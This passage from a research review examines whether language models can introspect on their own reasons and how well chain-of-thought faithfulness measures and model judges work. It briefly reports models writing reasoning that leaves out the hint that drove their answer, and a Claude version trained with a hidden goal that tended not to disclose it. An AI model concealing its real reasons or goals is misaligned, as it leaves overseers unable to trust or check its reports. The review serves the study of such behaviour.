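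The best evidence of self-knowledge would come from a model whose explanations change when its behaviour does, without new training examples to copy. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained the model to say how its answer would change if a given cue were removed, using replies that were correct for its original behaviour. They also penalised changes in that behaviour, but it still drifted somewhat. Suppose a hint made the original model switch from B to A, but the trained model answers B with or without the hint. The trained model should say that the hint makes no difference if it reports on itself, but would say that the hint matters if it had only memorised its training examples.

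When the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for judgments of personal disputes and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The researchers also patched activations from one input into another. Patches that changed the penalised model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89, against 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty), which suggests that the answer and the explanation share some computation.

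In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. The model then explained its answers to the nonsense questions with 90.5 percent accuracy, although they had not trained it to explain those. A version that had not learned these answers predicted them no better than chance.

These results are hard to attribute to copying. But each model trained on one narrow type of cue, and the question always pointed to that cue. The supervised models that learned to detect influences had the same help but still left those influences out of their explanations.

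## Whether a model knows its own reasons better than an outsider does

In a 1970s psychology experiment, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair furthest to the right much more often than the pair furthest to the left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed this experiment and others like it. People often gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their behaviour, and others who had only heard the situation described tended to guess the same reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour mostly by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. On this view, a person who gives the right reason may do so only because the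 obvious guess was correct.

A language model's explanations could be the same kind of guesses an outsider would make, even after training has made them more accurate. A model has privileged access to its reasons if it can explain its outputs better than an outsider with the same evidence can.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can know their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can know about without observing your own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have similar access to the processes that cause their judgments and choices, though they did not deny it for sensations. A "why" question is usually about those processes.

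### Predicting oneself and predicting someone else

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, devised the test that most later studies have followed:

1. The experimenters record the target model's answers to a large number of prompts, and turn them into questions about its behaviour. One question might ask for the second letter of the answer it would give to a certain prompt.
2. They train the target model to answer these questions.
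3. They train a second model on the same questions and answers about the target.
4. They test both models on new kinds of prompt.

If both models rely only on what they learned from the examples, the target should not consistently outperform the outsider, and a more capable outsider might do better. The models had to answer without any written reasoning, so the target couldn't write its answer to the prompt and then look at the second letter.

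Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's, so a difference in ability can't explain both results. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 percent, still below Llama's accuracy about itself. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

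The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new examples of questions about itself. This training also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, this counts against simple memorisation.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" as its next word and then work out that the second letter is "u". A more sceptical commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggests that the trained models may treat a question about the third letter of their own answer as a question about the third letter of the correct answer. Such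 a model would still predict itself well, because the answer it computes as correct is also the one it would give. Similarly, a voter can predict her own vote by thinking about which candidate is best, without examining her own mind.

On either reading, the target model has an advantage because it can run its own computation and the outsider can't. This helps with what-if questions, since the model could simulate its answer to a changed input, but it doesn't directly give the model a reason for its answer. The advantage also seems limited to short answers. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or tell whether their answers were biased towards an opinion in the prompt.

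### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations instead of predictions. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question, to measure how much an explanation's usefulness to predictors depends on which model wrote it. They used only predictors from outside both families to avoid favouring either explanation.

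In all five families, a model's own explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of the predictors' mistakes, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the substitutes removed. Part of this advantage may come from written reasoning, because most of the models could read their own chain of thought when they wrote the explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, also had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

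The substitutes still provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit, so another good model could have written most of what makes an explanation useful for prediction. The remaining 5 to 12 percent is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder's result, because the outsiders had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from. Suppose one model gives more weight to cholesterol than other models do, both when it diagnoses patients and when it writes about heart disease. Its explanations would match its decisions better than another model's would, even if it had no access to how it made those decisions. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of its diagnoses might have explained them equally well.

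### Describing activations

Li and colleagues applied Binder's approach to a model's internal computation. In their main experiment, the explainers had to describe features of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers inserted a feature into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to describe the kind of text that activates it. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

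A language model then rated descriptions of new features from 0 to 100 by comparing them with existing labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 with the help described below.

In two other tasks, Qwen3-8B was the target and Llama 3.1 8B was the outsider. Both models had to predict Qwen's answers after researchers patched its activations or removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. Qwen did better on both tasks, leading by 25 points on the hint task. But before training, it got only 8.9 percent of the hint questions exactly right, so any special access it had was of little use without training.

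### Experiments that found no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues ran Binder's test on the causes that CHIVE had found in real conversations, and got a different result. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit would change Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, within the margin of error. All the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

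In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether models can identify their own temperature (the randomness setting), an ability Comșa and Shanahan had given as an example of minimal introspection. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

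This result is weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. As Comșa and Shanahan note, a model has no direct access to its temperature, a setting that affects which word comes next. The model can infer its temperature only from the text it has already written, which an outsider can read too.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that some apparent successes didn't require internal access either. In one kind of earlier experiment, researchers sorted texts into groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort new texts. Because the groups were based on the model's activations, success seemed to show that it could monitor those activations. But simple classifiers did as well or better using only the initial numerical code for the input words, before the model had processed them in context. In one comparison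 using Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time and the model 48 percent. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by an arbitrary pattern in the activations that was unrelated to the texts' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it could reach by always choosing the more common group.

The table compares the main results. The scores use different scales, so only the two scores in each row are comparable.

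| Study | Task | Target | Target's own score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predicting a property of its answers | Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| Binder and colleagues | Predicting a property of its answers | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Removing predictors' mistakes | GPT-5 family | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Removing predictors' mistakes | Gemma 3 family | 35.0 | 33.2 |
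| Li and colleagues | Describing features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Predicting the effect of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predicting the effect of edits to real prompts | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Song and colleagues | Judging temperature | Four GPT and Gemini models | Chance | Chance |

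### Close relatives do as well

Li and colleagues also tested models closely related to the target, and the results change what the feature experiment seems to show. Llama 3 8B is an earlier release of the target, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a version trained to follow instructions. The last column of the table below gives scores from a harder test, in which the explainers described the target's full activations on ordinary text. As with OpenAI's neuron descriptions, the score is the correlation between simulated and real activations, but here it is multiplied by 100.

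| Explainer | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with prepared conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without it | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The earlier release did as well as the target on both tests, so being the same model gave no measurable advantage over being a very similar one. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. Llama 3.1 70B represents text with longer lists of numbers than the target does, so the researchers had to add a layer that converted the target's activations into a form it could use. When they prepared this layer in advance by matching the two models' activations, the 70B model's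 score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, which indicates that much of its disadvantage came from having to read unfamiliar activations.

Strictly speaking, the target did not explain itself in this experiment. The explainer was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained further, while the target stayed unchanged. The copy might explain the target better than a different model could because the two are similar, which would not show that a model has special access to its own reasons.

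Similarity could also explain other apparent advantages. Mayne and colleagues took substitute explanations only from other model families, so their results don't show whether an explanation from a model in the same family would have been as good as the model's own. Binder and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on one another, and each still predicted itself best, but those models may have been less alike than the two Llamas. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' predictions were and reported that the models failed to introspect.

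Similarity doesn't explain why the hint and CHIVE experiments disagree, since both used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results may differ because a model can simulate itself more easily in the hint experiments, where it only has to work out the one letter it would answer without a hint. To predict whether an edit would change one of CHIVE's behaviours, it would have to simulate a long reply and judge how often a certain feature would appear in it. Binder's models also failed on long replies.

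This account doesn't explain why Binder's team and Li got different results on hints. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder's team also trained models to predict the influence of hints but found no self-advantage, even though a hint question needs only a short simulation. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know why the results differ. Barez and colleagues reviewed some of this evidence and concluded that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

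### Planting a thought

Another way to test self-knowledge is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the activations for a concept such as dust, he asked the model about dust, recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. In a separate conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the dust activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

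With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

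A second experiment comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. Lindsey started the model's reply with a word that made no sense there, "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations beforehand, the model said it had intended the word. Its account of its output therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which no reader of the conversation could see. The claim that it had intended the word was still false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

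Singh and colleagues identify a confound in the first experiment. On every trial with an injection, someone had altered the model's activations and the model was in an unusual state, so the model could have been reporting any unusual state as an injection. To separate the two, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they also reported injected thoughts on trials where only the prompt was odd. When Singh and colleagues let the models say that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported nothing unusual. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model because it wasn't available outside Anthropic, so their results don't show that Claude was only detecting oddness. Lindsey's experiment doesn't rule out that possibility,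 however.

A model could not work out which concept someone had injected just by noticing that something was odd. But adding the activations for "dust" also makes a model more likely to say "dust", so it might name the right concept without having recognised it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found evidence for this in two very large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of trials, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", whereas if it had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

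Lederman and Mahowald liken this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who really do sense that something is unusual but make up a story about what it is. Even the detection is hard to interpret. At many places in the network, an injection made Qwen report an injection in *another* model about as often as in itself. At one of the places where this happened less, Qwen still said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as if it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real because Qwen made these false claims less often there than it reported injections.

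### What should count as introspection

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They think it was imitating how people describe writing. A model's correct report of its temperature setting meets their definition, because the setting affects the text from which the model infers it. Their definition follows philosophers who think people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's.

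Song and colleagues object that this would count learning from a thermometer that you have a fever as introspection. They require a process that gives more reliable information about the model than a third party could get from any process using the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey also excludes the temperature case, because he requires the state to influence the report internally, without passing through the model's written output. He adds that the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it, and acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

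Singh and colleagues agree that privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense but don't think it is sufficient. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold. It could detect injections very reliably, using information no outsider had, without representing anything about its own states. They think researchers will ultimately need to look inside models to tell such a mechanism from real self-monitoring.

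Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that the minimal criterion fails for three reasons. First, a model lacks a persistent subject, someone who has the mental states and continues to exist while examining them. Zakharova compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which may be full of introspection although the character doesn't exist. Second, people who introspect can't be wrong about *whose* state they are describing, but a model that judges its sampling temperature from a passage of text could make the same judgment about any other model's text. Third, many systems that clearly don't introspect, such as thermostats, monitor and regulate themselves.

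The objection about the subject is relevant to whether models have selves or conscious experiences, but it has little bearing on their explanations of their outputs. If a bank's model gives the applicant's age as its reason for refusing a loan, a regulator can check the claim without deciding whether the model is a persistent subject. The objection about misidentification is more relevant to testing, because it applies whenever a report rests only on public text. It applies less clearly to Lindsey's "bread" experiment, where the report depended on activations inside a particular run of the model.

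### Whether knowing why requires privileged access

On the simple account of knowing why, a boy knows why his house burned down if he learns from the fire chief that faulty wiring caused the fire. By the same standard, a model could know why it gave an answer from evidence available to everyone.

A model with privileged access to its own reasons can still explain them less accurately than a model without it. Suppose one model correctly explains 90 percent of its decisions, and an outsider with the same evidence does equally well. Another model correctly explains 50 percent of its decisions, while the best outsider explains 30 percent. Only the second model has privileged access, but a doctor relying on a model's explanations would be much better off with the first. Llama 70B had one of the largest self-advantages in these experiments, yet it explained its own decisions incorrectly more than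 half the time.

But a record of correct explanations isn't quite enough for knowledge, because the model might be repeating something that happens to be true. If the shoppers had chosen stockings for their quality, their explanations would have been right, but they gave the same explanations when quality wasn't the reason. The explanation also needs to depend on the reason, so that a different reason would have led to a different explanation. Lindsey calls this condition grounding. Guo and colleagues' models partly met it, since their explanations tended to change when their behaviour did. An outsider can meet it too, by repeatedly changing the model's input and observing what happens.

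Privileged access would still be useful in practice, because a model that can already read its own activations may need less training to describe them. In Li and colleagues' feature experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores with 0.8 percent of the training features. With the same share, Qwen3-8B reached 24 to 66 percent of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. The earlier Llama release might have learned as quickly as Llama 3.1 8B, but Li and colleagues did not report that comparison.

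A model's access to its own activations would help most when a reason leaves no trace in the text, as when training has given the model a hidden goal. The activations might contain the goal, while an outsider who reads one conversation may have no evidence of it. The model would also have to report the goal, however, which Anthropic's version of Claude with a hidden goal tended not to do.

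## How far the measures can be trusted

When researchers know the true reason for a model's output, they can test a measure by checking whether it scores a true explanation higher than a false one. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that the true reason isn't known for ordinary models. Researchers therefore validate measures on unusual cases: models they have edited, models they have trained to follow a chosen rule (as in Pando), or tasks where the answer shows how the model reached it.

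### Two edited models with the same answer

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited the facts stored in models. For example, one edited version of a model might store Berlin as the capital of France, and another might store London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" would be faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

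For each question, a measure scores both explanations on the same edited model. Its overall result, which Zaman and Srivastava call diagnosticity, is

D = (W + ½T) / N

where N is the number of questions, W is how often the faithful explanation scored higher, and T is how often the two tied. A measure that gave random scores would get about 0.5.

They tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects, and answering questions that take several steps. In one counting question, the edited model classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, so it still counts two fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit", but for a different reason. The table shows each measure's lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of model and task. The first four measures are Lanham and colleagues' interventions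 on written reasoning.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.561 | 0.893 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.435 | 0.859 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.402 | 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.385 | 0.556 |
| CC-SHAP, for chains of thought | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, for after-the-fact explanations | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.499 | 0.512 |

Only the replacement with dots reliably beat chance on every task with both models. Simulatability did badly because the predictor had to guess the answer to the original question, and both explanations pointed to the same answer, so nearly every pair tied. Tests like Mayne and colleagues' don't have this problem. Ties also hurt the other measures when they gave only a yes or a no. On fact-checking with Qwen, the replacement with dots scored 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.828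 when it recorded how far the answer's probability fell.

CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, had both the best and the worst result. Both came from the analogies, where the edits were least reliable. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt, then checked whether each model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did so for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. Without the analogies, CC-SHAP's results for chains of thought range from 0.442 to 0.598, so it may be consistently weak rather than erratic.

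Small details of the tests also affected the results. The dots test originally replaced every character of the explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set improved diagnosticity on every task except counting. Cutting the reasoning at a sensible point, instead of partway through a sentence, narrowed the gap between the two models on three of the four tasks.

The test is probably easier than real use, because its false explanations contradict something the model has just read. A real unfaithful explanation may contain only statements that the model accepts, such as that a patient's cholesterol is normal. The method also can't test measures, such as the inserted-word test, that require the model to write a new explanation for each changed input.

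### Answers that reveal how the model reached them

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoided editing by using tasks where the output reveals intermediate steps that the model must have computed. Similarly, a teacher can infer that a pupil who answers 32 to 17 + 25 has almost certainly forgotten to carry the 1. If the pupil's written working includes the carried digit, it doesn't match how the pupil got the answer.

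The BonaFide benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most of the measures tested on it performed close to chance, leaned strongly towards one verdict, and did worse on longer chains. The best measure distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains with a score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A different measure did best on single steps, with a score of 0.59. Neither measure worked well at the other's task, and both required a lot of computation. Gur-Arieh keeps a public leaderboard for new measures on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

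These results are less encouraging than Zaman and Srivastava's, and they are probably more relevant to practice. An auditor usually has one chain of thought and must decide whether to trust it, whereas Zaman and Srivastava tested only whether the measures could pick the better of two.

### Comparing measures with people's judgments

*FaithCoT-Bench* uses human labels instead of known reasons. People read chains of thought from four models and marked each as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic measures with these labels. Only a language model acting as a judge, which scored 0.782, beat a crude rule that called the reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong. The rule scored 0.696 on the same scale. It did well because 69 percent of the chains marked unfaithful led to wrong answers.

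One common measure removes each reasoning step in turn and records how much the answer's probability changes. It scored 0.349, meaning it tended to give unfaithful chains higher faithfulness scores. When the answer was right, the average change was 0.230 for chains that people judged faithful and 0.405 for those they judged unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one that depends on a made-up justification can't.

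This disagreement could come from errors in the human labels rather than in the measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and the people who labelled these chains may have been quicker to suspect reasoning that led to a wrong answer. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of chains, which they had labelled by adding hints and seeing whether the answer changed, without relying on anyone's impression of the text.

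The automatic measures were moderately informative when the answer was right (0.63 to 0.67 for the best three) but no better than chance when it was wrong. The judge's score also fell, from 0.830 for right answers to 0.679 for wrong ones. The benchmark's documentation had the codes for right and wrong answers swapped until a correction in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have reported these two results the wrong way round.

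### Do the measures agree with each other?

If several measures captured the same property, improving a model on one should improve it on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tested this by training three small models on one measure at a time. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four interventions raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases for school science questions and 51 of 72 for logic questions, where about 36 would be expected if the measures were unrelated. Training on Tutek and colleagues' forgetting test raised scores on the other measures more often, in 24 of 30 cases for science questions and 23 of 25 for logic questions. The measures therefore overlap, but not enough to substitute for one another.

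Even researchers who use the same test can get different results, as the two ways of scoring planted cues showed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) adds a third way, which is to search for key phrases without using the panel of models. Overall, the search alone counted 74.4 percent of the chains of thought as acknowledging the cue, the search and panel together counted 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7 percent. The ranking of models also changed with the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the search and panel, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the search and panel and third under Claude.

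Young used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two methods agreed beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases where they agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had given its verdicts at random, at its usual rate. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Claude agreed with the search and panel in 56.5 percent of cases. Chance would give 53.7 percent, so κ is only 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, only the search and panel counted an acknowledgement, and in the other 2, only Claude did. Agreement was highest for cues about an automatic grader, but κ was still only 0.42.

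Such disagreement predates language models' self-explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that measures also conflict when applied to methods that score how much each column in a data table influenced a prediction.

The question of whether larger models are more faithful shows how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Study | What it scored | Result for larger or newer models |
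|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Mentioning inserted words that mattered | Better |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Editing an input so that the answer changes | Better |
| Mayne and colleagues | Helping others predict answers | Better up to a modest size, then no clear trend |
| Young | Acknowledging planted cues | Almost no relationship |
| Bhan and colleagues | Citing concepts that matter internally | No consistent trend |
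| Matton and colleagues | Citing the concepts with the largest effects | Worse, with wide margins of error |
| Lanham and colleagues | Depending on the written reasoning | Less dependent on the same sums |

These findings can all be true, because a model might become better at naming influential words while depending less on its written reasoning. They also come from different models, and size may matter less than training. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), training method predicted Young's results better than parameter count did. A claim that larger models are "more faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

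### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) made a more general objection. They compared several tests on the same explanations and found that the results often conflicted. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* reports their conclusion that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than whether an explanation matches the computation inside the model. A test that changes the input and compares the new answer with the explanation uses only the model's input and output text.

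They proposed CC-SHAP as an alternative. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. A word's Shapley value is its average effect when it joins each possible combination of the other words. CC-SHAP has three steps:

1. Calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer.
2. Calculate how much each word of the input contributed to each word of the explanation, and combine these into one figure per input word.
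3. Compare the two lists of contributions.

The usual comparison is the cosine similarity,

S = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the contribution of input word i to the answer and bᵢ is its contribution to the explanation. The score is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and can fall as low as −1. Suppose a heart-disease verdict depended on three details as follows:

| Detail | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
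|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cholesterol | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chest pain | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The score is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. It is well below 1 because the answer depended mostly on age and the explanation mostly on cholesterol.

CC-SHAP improves on a search for mentions because it gives a graded score, covers every word of the input, and doesn't need the experimenter to guess which factor mattered. But Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still partly applies. Shapley values describe how the probabilities of a model's outputs depend on its inputs, so CC-SHAP tests consistency in more detail but doesn't examine the steps between input and output. It also doesn't take the explanation's meaning into account. If a model wrote "his age made no difference", the word for his age would probably have contributed a lot to that sentence. The explanation could then score highly because it depended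 on age, as the answer did, even though it is false.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to find which parts of the network influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation, then scores how well the two match. This addresses the objection about looking only at outputs, but a false statement about age could still depend on the same parts of the network as the answer.

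The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know what would change a model's decision. Testing outputs can show whether a bank's model would have decided differently if an applicant had been a different age. That is a fact about what causes the decision, even if the experimenter never looked inside the model.

### Three assumptions about how models reason

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests of their time to three assumptions, which Herrewijnen and colleagues restate and apply to language models:

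- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models break all three assumptions. A model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a difference in output needn't mean a difference in reasoning. Experimenters can account for this chance variation by asking each question many times and comparing how often each answer occurs, as Matton and colleagues did with 50 answers per question. But repetition can't show that matching outputs come from the same reasoning, because two different methods of addition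 can give identical totals on every run.

The prediction assumption fails because inputs that look the same to a person can get different answers. Changes in spacing, capitalization or punctuation can alter the answer, and adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. An experimenter who inserts a word may therefore be measuring the model's general sensitivity to wording. One remedy is to compare the word's effect with a baseline, the effect of a meaningless change. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to 20 percent of questions and a meaningless change of punctuation does so for 15 percent, most of the apparent effect has nothing to do with secrecy. Another remedy is to use natural inputs, as Mayne and colleagues did, though the experimenter then learns less about which difference mattered.

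The linearity assumption fails when factors interact, or when a model answers from memory and ignores the input. An experimenter can test whether the model is answering from memory by removing all the relevant information. If the model still gives the same answer, removing one detail at a time will reveal little. To detect interactions, the experimenter has to change several factors together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

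These replies improve the tests but don't make their assumptions true. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also study whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness.

### Language models as judges

Many of these tests rely on a language model to read the explanations, so its mistakes affect the score. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured such mistakes using 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version and asked three models whether that step followed from the ones before it. They also asked about the original steps, to count false alarms.

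| Judge | Bad steps detected | Good steps wrongly flagged | Bad step located in the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | between the other two |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% |

False alarms matter most when bad steps are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 steps were illogical, DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag about 95 of them along with 266 good steps. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right, compared with about half of o4-mini's. When the judges read whole solutions, they reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of the flawless ones.

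The judges also overrated completeness. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70 percent of the steps in the middle of each solution, and the judges still gave an average of about 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 assigned the reference scores after seeing the full solution, so they aren't independent of the judges. But a score of 3 is hard to defend when most of the middle is missing.

This benchmark tests whether judges can spot bad logic, which is easier than spotting an unfaithful explanation. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B received a hint and wrote a seemingly sound derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A judge who saw only that text would have had no reason to object.

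Model judges also don't reliably reproduce people's impressions. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked 48 people to rate how trustworthy and coherent explanations were. The people agreed with each other fairly well (0.71 for ordinary explanations and 0.64 for counterfactuals, where 1 is complete agreement), but the model judges' ratings correlated only weakly or even negatively with theirs. The study measured plausibility, so it doesn't show how well the same judges would detect unfaithfulness, but it is a reason to check a judge against people before using it in their place.

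### What developers report

Developers have had trouble finding a measure they trust enough to publish. Mayne and colleagues recount that Anthropic had none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after it dropped the planted-cue test. The validation studies of 2026 don't offer an obvious replacement, since even the best measure on BonaFide often classifies unfaithful reasoning as faithful.

A developer that publishes a figure can make it easier to interpret. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several methods of classifying the explanations, along with the full instructions given to any model used as a judge. His three methods gave results of 91.6, 94.8 and 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on the same chains of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends combining cue tests with other tests, such as those that alter the reasoning or trace causes inside the model.
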